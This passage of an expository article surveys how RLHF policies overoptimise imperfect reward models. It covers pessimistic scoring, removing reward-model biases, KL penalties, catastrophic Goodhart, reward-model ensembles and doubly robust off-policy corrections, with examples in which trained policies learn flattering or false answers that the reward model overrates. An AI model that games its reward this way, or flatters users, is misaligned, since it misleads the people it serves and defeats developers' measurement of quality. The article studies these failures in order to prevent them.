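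Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person making that single comparison picks the false answer with probability σ(−1), or 27%. If they do, the best-fitting model gives false claims a positive value, as large as the limits on its parameters allow. A policy that maximises predicted reward then writes the false, friendly answer, whose true reward is 1 point below that of the best answer. The expected loss is about 0.27 for large n and does not shrink as n grows, because every further comparison goes to the same other pair. Zhu and colleagues' theorem states a loss of at least 0.1 for any n above 1, though their proof only covers n above 500.

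Pessimism repairs this by scoring each policy at the lowest reward compatible with the data. Zhu and colleagues define "compatible" using a confidence set, which contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ, and measure reward relative to a reference answer. If the accurate plain answer is the reference, it scores 0. As long as the set contains the true parameters, the false friendly answer cannot score above −0.9, so the policy will not choose it. The accurate friendly answer scores about 0.1 minus a margin proportional to 1/√n, since almost all the comparisons measure the value of tone. The policy chooses this best answer when there are enough comparisons, but with few it may choose the accurate plain answer and lose 0.1.

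This works because a score that is never too high removes one of the two sources of loss described earlier, the overestimate of the chosen policy. Only the underestimate of the best policy remains. The data therefore need to cover the best policy but not every policy that training might consider. With d features, Zhu and colleagues bound the loss by a constant times

√[(d + log(1/δ))/n] × (coverage factor).

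The coverage factor is small when the comparisons precisely determine the difference between the best policy's answers and the reference. If they don't, the same guarantee holds relative to any other policy that the comparisons do cover.

The confidence set accounts for chance in people's choices but not for a feature missing from the model. With more data, the earlier warmth model, which cannot distinguish good answers from flattering ones, would produce a narrower confidence set around the wrong scores. Zhu and colleagues also assume that the features are known and fixed, and they acknowledge that developers may be unable to run the method directly on a neural network. They suggest approximations, including a KL penalty.

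Developers could also allocate their comparisons differently. If 21 people compared the false plain answer with the accurate one, the chance that most would prefer the false answer would drop from 27% to about 1%. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for pairs whose differences the existing data cover poorly.

### Removing biases that developers can name

When developers know that a reward model favours long or heavily formatted answers, they can try to remove that bias. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) do this without retraining the model. They chose five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the question's wording, exclamation marks and bold text. Using 500 examples, they found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with each feature. Whenever the reward model scores an answer,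 the method sets those neurons, less than 2% of the model's total, to their median activity, so they no longer vary with the feature.

The researchers then used reward models to label answers and trained Llama 3 8B on the labels with DPO. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained model's answers with its own. The table also gives results for two simpler corrections, a fixed penalty per character and a regression that estimates how the score depends on length. "Adjusted" win rates correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

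| Reward model and correction | Adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, none | 37.5% | 47.5% | – |
| Length penalty | 44.5% | 40.2% | −28% |
| Length regression | 39.8% | 47.6% | −3% |
| Neuron editing | 41.9% | 50.1% | 0% |
| 7 billion parameters, none | 37.8% | 49.7% | – |
| Length penalty | 44.0% | 46.9% | −21% |
| Length regression | 43.1% | 47.1% | −19% |
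| Neuron editing | 39.5% | 51.2% | −1% |

Neuron editing improved both win rates, and the smaller edited model did about as well as an unedited one with 70 billion parameters (40.6% adjusted and 49.6% raw). But the answers stayed the same length, so a weaker length bias may not explain the gains. On a public benchmark, editing raised the larger model's accuracy only from 77.9% to 78.0% on pairs where the better answer was shorter, compared with 86.0% for the regression. But the regression can overcorrect. On another benchmark, it raised accuracy from 50% to 80% where the better answer was plainer, and lowered it from 88% to 60% where the better answer had more elaborate formatting. The gains from editing also varied with the language model being trained. With Gemma 2 9B instead of Llama, editing the smaller reward model slightly lowered the raw win rate.

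*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing biases while the reward model is being trained. A second, small network learns to predict a biased feature, such as which answer is longer, from the reward model's internal representation of the two answers. Training alternates between improving this network and changing the reward model so that it predicts people's choices but its representation reveals less about the biased feature. The penalty on the reward model is an estimate of mutual information, which measures any statistical dependence between two quantities. Earlier methods penalised linear correlation, which can be zero even when a score depends strongly on length, for example if it rises up to a medium length and then falls. In the paper's tests on length, format and sycophancy, the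 method reduced the targeted biases and improved the trained language models on several benchmarks.

Both methods require developers to identify and measure each bias in advance. A reward model corrected for length bias may still overrate jargon, in which case training will make jargon more common. Removing a feature can also discard real information, since readers preferred lists in the rewriting experiments described earlier. A correction can go too far, as the strongest length correction did in the mathematics runs.

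### What a KL penalty can and cannot limit

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several strengths of KL penalty. At any given KL divergence from the starting policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score. It made training settle closer to the starting policy without producing better policies along the way, an effect the researchers compared to early stopping. They warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

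Early stopping helps if developers stop near the peak of the true value. The predicted value keeps rising past that peak, so developers need some measurement of the true reward to find a good β.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a small KL divergence may not limit the reward model's error at all if the error is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of ever larger values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns. A reward model with heavy-tailed error would rarely overrate a text by a huge amount, but it would do so more often than if the probability fell exponentially.

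Suppose the reference policy writes a text scoring above s with probability 1/s², so that scores above 10,000 occur once in 100 million texts. If a new policy writes such texts once in 1,000 times, its average score rises by more than 10 points, while its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.01. If it instead writes texts scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, the average rises by at least as much and the divergence is only about 0.0002. With an exponential tail, where scores above s have probability e^(−s), the same two changes would each produce a divergence of about 10.

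Kwa and colleagues show that if the score is heavy-tailed, then for any target, however high, and any divergence from the reference policy, however small, some policy exceeds the target within that divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy's true value is almost the same as the reference policy's, so the predicted gain is almost entirely error. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The result applies to any positive β, because a heavy-tailed score makes the average of exp(r̂/β) infinite, and the penalised objective then has no maximum. However, the theorem only shows that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, and they note that a bounded reward rules the problem out.

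They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed, hence light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found nothing above 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A model that wrote the top-scoring sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by only 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and both reward models are old and small, but these tests give no evidence that heavy tails caused the declines seen in experiments.

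Light-tailed errors guarantee success only if they are also independent of the true reward. Averaging zero at every level of quality isn't enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores every answer correctly except those with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Almost all the highest-scoring answers are mediocre ones with large positive errors. As the required score rises, their average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives this limit as 0.) Kwa and colleagues consider this general kind of dependence the most likely explanation for the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured.

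### Several reward models instead of one

If a reward model's errors are partly accidental, several models should give different scores to a text that one of them overrates. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, first tested this idea systematically in language models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the ground truth. They trained five proxy models on the same data, varying only the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. The reward was either the average of the five scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

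Under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 drafts, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a typical single proxy, and by about 75% when the researchers had reversed a quarter of the training labels. The two cautious scores showed no overoptimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, caution reduced the decline but did not remove it. Combining caution with a KL penalty of β = 0.01 prevented the decline without visibly lowering performance, whereas a single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

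Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained five base language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data. But when scoring the same 16 drafts, two models with different pretraining gave their top scores to different drafts more than half the time. Models that shared pretraining tended to overrate the same drafts. In a summarisation task, best-of-n sampling with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining reached 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining reached 90%.

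Training reward models on comparisons leaves the overall level of each model's scores arbitrary. If one model's scores are all 10 points higher than another's, the lowest or median score across the models means little. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small penalty that pulled the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

Even the more varied ensembles shared errors, which Eisenstein and colleagues call herding. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training on an ensemble's average score, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists, and the same happened with three of the five members used alone. In summarisation, the average length doubled. When the researchers rewarded factual consistency instead, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since making fewer claims leaves less room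 for error. Reward models trained on the same preferences can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement is not evidence that they are accurate.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues formalised this observation by splitting each model's error into a shared part and an individual part that averages zero across training runs. Averaging k independently trained models shrinks the individual part in proportion to 1/√k but leaves the shared part unchanged. They proved that the true value of a policy trained on the ensemble converges at the same rate to that of a policy trained on the shared average. An ensemble therefore approaches the ideal result if its members are right on average, and a biased one otherwise. The guarantee is weakest when the KL penalty is weak. For rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the constant in the bound can be as large as 5 billion. The paper includes no experiments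 with ensembles.

Taking the lowest score doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose five models give the flattering answer from the earlier example an average score of 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and all score the good answer 0.8. The lowest of the five scores for the flattering answer will be 0.88 on average, which is still higher than the good answer's score.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calculate how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of extra models. In their simplified case, m models each score the right and wrong answers to a yes-or-no question. The right answer's lead is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and the leads of any two models have correlation η. Adding up the scores then identifies the right answer with probability

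Φ(√(m / (σ²[1 + η(m − 1)]))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 2, one model is right 69% of the time. Five uncorrelated models would be right 87% of the time, and 20 would be right 99% of the time. If the correlation is 0.5, five models reach 74%, and no number of models can exceed 76%.

### Adjusting the trade-off when the model answers

The same paper changes how a system combines the reward with the reference policy at inference time, when a user asks a question. The usual solution multiplies π_ref by exp(r̂/β). Wang and colleagues also raise π_ref to a power a, which gives

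π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^a × exp(t r̂(x, y)), with t = 1/β.

Setting a above 1 favours texts to which the reference policy already assigns high probability, while a = 0 ignores those probabilities. This adjustment is called tempering. A negative t reverses the reward, which helps if the reward model is wrong more often than chance. For long texts, the system samples candidates from the reference policy and chooses among them with probabilities that approximate the formula.

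In the three-answer example, tempering can raise the true value further than a KL penalty can. No choice of β raises it above 0.551, but tempering with a = 10 and t = 90 raises it to 0.78, and the system then gives good answers 96% of the time. It rarely gives flattering answers because they are too unlikely under the reference policy, and it rarely gives ordinary ones because their predicted reward is too low. But the same adjustment would do harm if the best answers were the rare ones, and we can't tell from the predictions which case applies.

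Wang and colleagues therefore choose the settings using 200 examples with known correct answers. They tested this on multiple-choice science questions with images, combining a model that answered 63.4% correctly on its own with artificial rewards of varying accuracy. The calibrated combination generally did at least as well as the better of its two components. When the reward was no better than guessing and they did not allow a negative t, calibration set t to zero, so the reward had no effect.

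The method also extends to several scoring models with separate weights. In a test on school mathematics problems, Qwen2 1.5B generated up to 200 candidate solutions per problem and four language models scored them. Choosing the solution with the highest calibrated total gave 66.0% accuracy on average, compared with 56.0% with equal weights, 63.2% for the best of the simpler best-of-n methods and 44.1% for unaided answers. With a stronger generator, Phi-3.5, calibration did not improve on the best simpler method. The gains did not come from predictions alone, because the 200 known answers determined how much weight each scoring model received.

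### Fresh labels on the policy's own answers

Even with more data from the old policy, debiasing, penalties or ensembles, developers must still guess the reward of texts that people have seldom or never judged. They can instead show readers what the trained policy writes, add their judgements to the data, refit the reward model and train again. This measures the true reward of the kinds of text the policy now produces, so a rare error that training has made common becomes easy to find.

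In the three-answer example, 100 rated answers from the starting policy may well include no flattering ones, but 100 from the policy trained with β = 0.1 will almost certainly include many. If the refitted model scores flattery correctly, training again from the original policy with the same β raises the true value from 0.488 to 0.700.

One round of fresh labels may not be enough, because the next policy can move towards another kind of text that the reward model overrates. Fresh labels also do little to reveal good texts that the reward model underrates, so developers need to label some texts that the policy rarely produces. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' advice to compare poorly covered pairs.

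Refitting can replace one error with another if the model's form is wrong. When a policy writes good and flattering answers equally often, the warmth model fits best by scoring both 0.45. Ordinary answers score 0.5, so the next round of training would discard the good answers along with the flattery. And if readers reward flattery, as ChatGPT's users may have done in April 2025, new ratings from the same readers will have the same bias.

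## How can real outcomes be used to correct the model's predictions?

To collect new ratings, developers must show people a new policy's texts before anyone knows how good the texts are. But they usually already have ratings of the reference policy's texts. By weighting these ratings suitably, they can estimate the new policy's value and correct the outcome model's prediction of it.

### Two estimates built on real ratings

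Suppose there are n records, each with a prompt xᵢ, a text yᵢ from the reference policy and one reader's rating Rᵢ. The readers come from the target population and did not choose what they read, so the ratings of a text average out to its true reward. The importance-weighted estimate of the new policy's value is

(1/n) Σ wᵢ Rᵢ, with wᵢ = π(yᵢ | xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ | xᵢ).

This is the calculation that gave exactly 2.5 in the shop. Its average over repeated samples is

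Σ π_ref(y | x) · [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] · r(x, y) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) = V(π),

so it is unbiased whenever π_ref gives some probability to every text that π might write. The doubly robust estimate also uses the outcome model. It adds to the plug-in value a weighted average of observed outcome minus prediction:

E_π[r̂] + (1/n) Σ wᵢ (Rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, yᵢ)).

Developers can compute the plug-in value as precisely as they like by generating and scoring enough texts from the new policy. The added term uses real ratings to estimate how much the model overrates or underrates the new policy's texts. Dudík and colleagues took the formula from a 1976 paper on regression by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman and applied it to policies.

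To see why it is called doubly robust, suppose the developers use weights ŵ that may differ from the correct weights w. The plug-in value exceeds the true value by E_π_ref[w e], as shown earlier. The added term averages E_π_ref[ŵ (r − r̂)] = −E_π_ref[ŵ e]. The bias of the whole estimate is therefore

E_π_ref[(w − ŵ) e].

The bias is zero if the weights are right (ŵ = w) or if the outcome model is right (e = 0). Otherwise it is the average product of the two errors. If the weights are wrong because the developers used an estimate π̂_ref of the old policy's probabilities, the bias can also be written as E_π[(1 − π_ref/π̂_ref) e], the form Dudík and colleagues use.

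Multiplying two small errors gives a smaller one. If π_ref/π̂_ref is always within 10% of 1 and every prediction is within 0.1 of the truth, the bias is at most 0.01, while the plug-in value could be off by 0.1. But the error in the weights can be large. If developers estimate a text's old probability at a tenth of its real value, the factor in brackets is 1 − 10 = −9, which turns an overestimate of 0.1 into an underestimate of 0.9.

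The proof also assumes that the outcome model was fixed before the ratings were collected. A flexible model fitted to the same ratings can reproduce them almost exactly, so the correction is close to zero even if the model is badly wrong about other texts. Jiang and Li therefore fit the model on one part of the data and compute the correction on the rest. They then swap the parts and average the two results, so that no data is wasted. The policy must not depend on the ratings used in the correction either, although it can share training data with the outcome model.

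### A test on nine datasets

In 2011, Dudík and colleagues compared the three estimates on nine public datasets of items to be sorted into classes, such as handwritten digits. The new policy was a trained classifier, and they estimated its error rate. They knew the right answers for the test items, so they could also calculate the true error rate. To produce the estimates, they picked a class at random for each item and revealed only whether that class was right. With k classes, an outcome had a weight of k if the random class matched the classifier's choice and zero otherwise. The outcome model was a linear regression fitted to separate data.

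Over 500 repetitions, the direct method, which uses only the plug-in value, had a bias of between 0.063 and 0.281, depending on the dataset. The bias of the two weighted estimates was never above 0.007. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Items | Direct method | Importance-weighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 214 | 0.147 | 0.194 | 0.142 |
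| Ecoli | 336 | 0.129 | 0.137 | 0.101 |
| Vehicle | 846 | 0.281 | 0.062 | 0.058 |
| Pendigits | 10,992 | 0.208 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Letter | 20,000 | 0.213 | 0.049 | 0.030 |

On the two smallest datasets, the direct method beat plain weighting despite its bias. Glass, one of the two, has six classes and about 107 test items, so the random class matched the classifier's choice only about 18 times. The doubly robust estimate had the lowest error on seven of the nine datasets, tied with plain weighting on one and was slightly worse on Pendigits. The conditions favoured weighting, because the researchers knew the old probabilities exactly and no weight exceeded 26.

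Dudík and colleagues also trained new classifiers, filling in the hidden outcomes with either plain weighting or the doubly robust method. The doubly robust method produced the more accurate classifier on every dataset with both learning algorithms. On Pendigits, one algorithm's error rate was 13% with the doubly robust method and 54% with plain weighting. They left the direct method out of this test because its value estimates had been worse. But a model with biased value estimates can still rank policies correctly, so the experiment does not show whether correcting an outcome model leads to better policies than using it uncorrected.

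### Correcting the three-answer example

In the three-answer example, the policy trained with β = 0.05 flatters 85.5% of the time. Its predicted value is 0.970, but its true value is 0.200. The table shows the correction calculated from the reference policy's answers, assuming unlimited data.

| Answer | Share of old data | Weight | Outcome minus prediction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
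| Good | 0.09 | 1.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattering | 0.01 | 85.5 | −0.9 | −0.770 |

The doubly robust estimate is 0.970 − 0.770 = 0.200, which is exactly right. However, the whole correction comes from 1% of the answers, each with a weight of nearly 86.

With only 100 labels, the estimate is right on average, but most single estimates are far off because they depend on how many flattering answers happen to be in the sample. In 37% of samples there are none, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.970. Another 37% contain exactly one, which gives an estimate of 0.200. The remaining 26% contain two or more, which gives an estimate of −0.57 or lower, although no reward is below 0.1.

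A common way to express this loss of precision is the effective sample size, the number of ratings of the new policy's own texts that would give an equally precise average. If ratings are equally noisy for all texts, it is about

n / E_π_ref[w²].

The denominator equals the coverage measure C(π) from earlier. At β = 0.05 it is 73, so 1,000 old labels are worth about 14 new ones. They are worth about 68 at β = 0.1 and about 480 at β = 0.2. Old labels are therefore less useful for checking a policy after strong optimisation, which is when the outcome model most needs checking.

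A good outcome model reduces the variance, because the weights then multiply small errors instead of whole rewards, but a bad one can increase it. In the example, the model's error on flattering answers (0.9) is much larger than their reward (0.1). With 1,000 labels and no noise in the ratings, the doubly robust estimate has a standard error of 0.24, compared with 0.03 for plain weighting. Plain weighting does this well partly because rewards happen to be measured from zero. If every reward and prediction were 1 higher, the standard error of plain weighting would be 0.30, and the doubly robust estimate's would still be 0.24.

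Even a perfect outcome model can't remove the noise in individual ratings. If ratings scatter around the true reward with a standard deviation of 0.3, 1,000 old labels give a standard error of at least 0.08 at β = 0.05. The same number of labels on the new policy's answers would give about 0.01.

### Why long texts make the weights extreme

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the importance weight is a product of ratios, one per token. If the new policy makes every token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely, the answer's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it makes every token 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004.

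If the ratio at each token varies independently around 1 with a standard deviation of only 0.1, the average squared weight is 1.01 for one token and 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, for a text of 500 tokens. At that length, 1,000 weighted labels give an estimate about as precise as seven unweighted labels would.

Jiang and Li studied such products for sequences of decisions and noted that the variance easily grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. They also proved a limit on what any unbiased estimate can achieve when the outcome may depend on the entire history, as a reader's rating depends on the whole text. For a text that someone rates once, at the end, their lower bound on the variance from n records becomes

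(1/n) × (variance of the policy's value across prompts + E_π_ref[w² × variance of a single rating]).

A doubly robust estimate with a perfect outcome model reaches this bound, so no other unbiased method can do better without further assumptions. Developers can get a lower variance by assuming that similar texts have similar rewards and again relying on a fitted outcome model, but that model may be wrong.

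### Clipping the weights, and texts that never appear

Developers often limit the damage from extreme weights by clipping them at some maximum M. Clipping deliberately makes the weights wrong, so by the formula above it adds a bias of

E_π_ref[(w − min(w, M)) e].

Developers who clip the weights are in effect relying on the outcome model for the part they cut off. With a limit of M = 10 at β = 0.05, each flattering answer counts 10 times instead of 85.5 times, so the correction shrinks from −0.770 to −0.090 and the estimate becomes 0.880. With 1,000 labels, clipping cuts the standard error from 0.24 to 0.03 but brings back 0.68 of the original bias of 0.77. At β = 0.2 no weight reaches 10, so the same limit changes nothing. Dudík and colleagues (2014) point out that clipping works well when the outcome model is accurate on the heavily weighted texts, but developers have few ratings for checking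 its accuracy there.

A milder correction is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. If a sample of 100 contains two flattering answers, this changes the estimate from −0.57 to about 0.14. It doesn't help when the sample contains no flattering answers.

If π_ref never produces a text, there is no rating for the weight to multiply. If the reference policy in the example had never flattered anyone, the doubly robust estimate would stay at 0.970, because it uses the model's predictions for missing texts. The importance-weighted estimate would be 0.115, because it counts missing texts as zero. Neither the weights nor the ratings would reveal a problem with the predictions.

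Texts written to a design can have such gaps. In the Hong Kong experiment, researchers assembled every text from a fixed pool of passages, so no other wording could appear. Lin and colleagues thought gaps were unlikely to matter in practice, since developers often fine-tune a model on the same kind of text before optimising it. Fine-tuning makes the new policy's texts resemble the rated ones, but it doesn't supply ratings for the texts that differ.

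### When both models are slightly wrong

Double robustness gives a good result if either model is right, but in practice both are usually a little wrong. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, tested this case with a simulated survey in which about half of the people did not answer. The aim was to estimate the population's average answer, which was 210. An outcome model predicted the missing answers, and a second model estimated each person's probability of answering. The inverse of that probability was that person's weight.

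The simulated analyst saw only distorted versions of the four variables that determined both the answers and who gave them. The resulting models were wrong but appeared to fit well. The outcome model explained 81% of the variation in the observed answers, the usual checks showed few problems, and both models' fitted values had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct models. The table gives the typical error over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people.

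| Which model is right | Outcome model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.17 | 1.81 | 1.17 |
| Only the probabilities | 1.72 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Only the outcome model | 1.17 | 12.10 | 1.49 |
| Neither | 1.72 | 12.10 | 157.21 |

The first three rows match the theory. In the last row, the correction made the estimate about 90 times worse. A few samples with very large errors account for much of this, but the median error was also higher, at 5.32 compared with 1.15 for the outcome model alone. Kang and Schafer tried several other doubly robust methods, and some did much better, but none beat the uncorrected outcome model when both models were wrong. They concluded that using two wrong models is not necessarily better than using one.

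In *Comment*, one of several replies the journal published, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) blamed the extreme weights. When they repeated the simulation, one sample gave an estimate of −2,213 and contained a person whose correct weight was about 39 but whose estimated weight was 17,068. They added that if the answers had been yes or no, weighting without dividing by the sum of the weights would have put the share of yes answers in such a sample above 1,700%. They argued that with weights like these, analysts should give up exact unbiasedness and use estimates that always stay within the possible range.

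They also reversed the simulation by hiding the answers that had been observed and revealing those that had been missing. The uncorrected outcome model now had a typical error of 5.2, compared with 3.0 to 3.4 for all the doubly robust estimates and 2.5 for plain weighting. An analyst with real data could not tell which of the two situations applied. Robins and colleagues therefore recommend that analysts facing highly variable weights either make no estimate or report how much the answer changes across many models.

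Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in another *Comment*, agreed that a few very small probabilities can ruin the estimate, and noted that it is just as easy to construct a case in which the outcome model fails. They suggested a hybrid that uses predictions alone where the probability of observing an outcome is very low and the doubly robust formula elsewhere. In the three-answer example, using predictions alone for flattering answers would leave the whole bias of 0.77 in place.

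In their *Rejoinder* (2007), Kang and Schafer accepted that doubly robust estimates often work well and that outcome models can fail too. Their own outcome model had done well partly by luck, because it predicted too low in the middle of the range and too high at the ends, and these errors nearly cancelled. But Kang and Schafer maintained that extreme or poorly estimated weights can do more harm than good.

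Developers of language models can avoid part of this problem. If they know which model wrote the rated texts and with what settings, they can calculate exactly how likely it was to write each text, and the doubly robust estimate is unbiased even with a poor outcome model. If people wrote the texts, developers have to estimate these probabilities, and both the probability model and the outcome model can be wrong. In either case, long texts produce extreme weights.

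Kang and Schafer also suggested using the probabilities to find faults in the outcome model, whether or not they are also used as weights. Tan, another commentator, devised a variant of the simulation in which the outcome model fitted the observed answers almost perfectly but was wrong about many of the missing ones. A plot of the model's errors against the estimated probabilities showed the fault. After Kang and Schafer added terms to the model to remove the pattern, it performed as well as the best doubly robust estimates. Developers could group their rated texts by importance weight and average the outcome model's errors in each group. In the three-answer example, the average error would be zero for ordinary and good answers and 0.9 for flattering answers, the most heavily weighted group, provided the sample contained at least one.

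## Does the correction help when language models are trained with it?

The doubly robust formula gives an estimate for any policy, so developers can also train a language model to maximise that estimate. Training is a harder test of the formula than evaluation because an estimate that is unbiased for every fixed policy can still be too high for the policy that maximises it (the optimiser's curse). Errors in the importance weights can also mislead training, just as errors in the outcome model can.

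### Four ways to train on ratings

Lin and colleagues compared four ways of training Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta, on texts with ratings. In the first, "fine-tuning only", the model just learned to imitate the dataset's texts. The other three started from this fine-tuned model and maximised different estimates of its value. "Weighting only" used the importance-weighted average of real ratings, "outcome model only" used the plug-in value, and "doubly robust" combined the two:

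(1/n) Σ ŵᵢ (Rᵢ − r̂(yᵢ)) + (1/m) Σ [π(ỹⱼ)/π₀(ỹⱼ)] r̂(ỹⱼ).

The first sum is the correction, which covers the n rated texts. The second is the plug-in value. Computing it directly would require new texts from the policy after every change, so the researchers sampled m texts ỹⱼ from a fixed pre-trained model π₀ and reweighted them. They did the same when training on the outcome model alone. (The paper calls the three methods CPO, OO-RLHF and DR-CPO.)

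The experiments used two datasets. The first, Hate Speech, contains comments from the social media sites Reddit and Gab that crowdworkers marked as hateful or not. The aim was to write less hateful text, and the outcome model was also built on Llama 2 7B. The second dataset was the Hong Kong texts described earlier. Here the aim was to raise readers' support for US involvement, and the outcome model was the linear regression on word categories. All the training used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, so the researchers expected small differences.

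To compare the policies, the researchers cut held-out texts at random points and had each policy complete 2,000 of the resulting prompts per dataset. GPT-4 then chose the less hateful or more convincing of two completions. They also estimated each policy's value with and without the correction.

| Training | Hong Kong, predicted | Correction | Hong Kong, corrected | Hate Speech, predicted | Hate Speech, corrected |
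|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 24.761 | −0.256 | 24.505 | 0.242 | 0.219 |
| Outcome model only | 25.009 | −2.753 | 22.256 | 0.249 | 0.244 |
| Weighting only | 24.715 | +1.254 | 25.969 | 0.242 | 0.230 |
| Doubly robust | 24.893 | +0.269 | 25.162 | 0.250 | 0.245 |

On the Hong Kong data, the outcome model scored the policy trained on it highest, 0.25 above fine-tuning only. The same policy had the lowest corrected estimate, 2.25 below fine-tuning only, so choosing by predicted value would have selected the wrong policy. By the corrected estimate, training on the predictions increased the model's overestimate from about 0.3 to 2.8. The paper therefore concludes that outcome modelling alone can be insufficient.

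On Hate Speech, by contrast, the correction hardly mattered. Training on the outcome model alone, which was a language model, raised the corrected value from 0.219 to 0.244, compared with 0.245 for doubly robust training.

### GPT-4's choices

The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the first method to the second, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Hong Kong | Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|
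| Weighting only over fine-tuning only | 52.8% (50.6–55.0) | 51.7% (49.5–53.9) |
| Weighting only over outcome model only | 54.2% (52.0–56.4) | 53.8% (51.6–56.0) |
| Doubly robust over fine-tuning only | 47.7% (45.5–49.9) | 52.4% (50.2–54.6) |
| Doubly robust over outcome model only | 48.2% (46.0–50.4) | 56.0% (53.8–58.2) |
| Doubly robust over weighting only | 44.1% (41.9–46.3) | 51.8% (49.6–54.0) |

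GPT-4's choices only partly agree with the estimated values. On the Hong Kong data, weighting ranked first by both measures. But doubly robust training had a corrected value 2.9 points higher than training on the outcome model alone, while GPT-4 had no clear preference between them. GPT-4 also preferred fine-tuning alone over doubly robust training, although fine-tuning alone had a lower corrected value. On Hate Speech, doubly robust and outcome-only training had almost equal corrected values, yet GPT-4 chose the doubly robust policy's text 56% of the time.

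The paper does not directly compare outcome-only training with fine-tuning alone, the comparison that matters most here. The indirect evidence from the Hong Kong data is weak. Weighting beat the outcome-only policy 54.2% of the time and fine-tuning alone 52.8% of the time, but this gap is smaller than the margin of error on either figure. The finding that outcome-only training did worse than no optimisation therefore depends mainly on the corrected estimate, which the paper gives without a margin of error.

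Lin and colleagues attribute weighting's strong performance on the Hong Kong data to how hard these ratings are to predict. They prove that adding an outcome model reduces the variance of the weighted estimate if the model predicts better than a constant and m is much larger than n. A poor outcome model can add noise, as in the three-answer example.

### Could something other than bias explain the result?

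To check GPT-4's choices, the researchers had 30 people judge 200 of the Hong Kong pairs, with an average of three judgements per pair. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.170 between people and 0.219 between people and GPT-4. If judges choose each side equally often, two people agree on 58.5% of pairs, and a person and GPT-4 agree on 61%. GPT-4 was therefore about as good a judge as another person, but the task was hard for everyone.

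Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference, not create one. If each judge independently picks the truly better text at a fixed rate, the agreement figures imply that people are right 71% of the time and GPT-4 77%, and GPT-4's 54.2% would correspond to a true win rate of about 58%. A taste that GPT-4 does not share with readers is a more serious concern, because it could consistently favour one method. The task also differed, because GPT-4 compared two texts for persuasiveness, whereas the original respondents read one text and then gave their own opinion.

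The linear outcome model is a likely source of bias, which supports the paper's explanation. It was fitted to texts about Hong Kong, but during language model training it scored texts from π₀, which had not been fine-tuned on those texts. A regression on word categories can easily mispredict outcomes for texts unlike those it was fitted to. The weakness of the outcome model also limits how widely the result applies, because a better one might have done less harm.

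The corrected values could also be wrong. The unbiasedness theorem requires either correct weights or a correct outcome model, and the researchers had neither. They knew the probabilities with which the experiment had assembled its texts, but found that weights based on a language model's estimates of those probabilities worked better. Overlap was also missing, because nobody had rated wordings from outside the experiment's fixed pool of passages. The estimated weights are ratios of two language models' probabilities, so they can look moderate even though most of what the new policy writes has no counterpart in the data. When both the weights and the outcome model are wrong, the doubly robust estimate can be worse than the prediction it corrects, as in Kang and Schafer's simulation.

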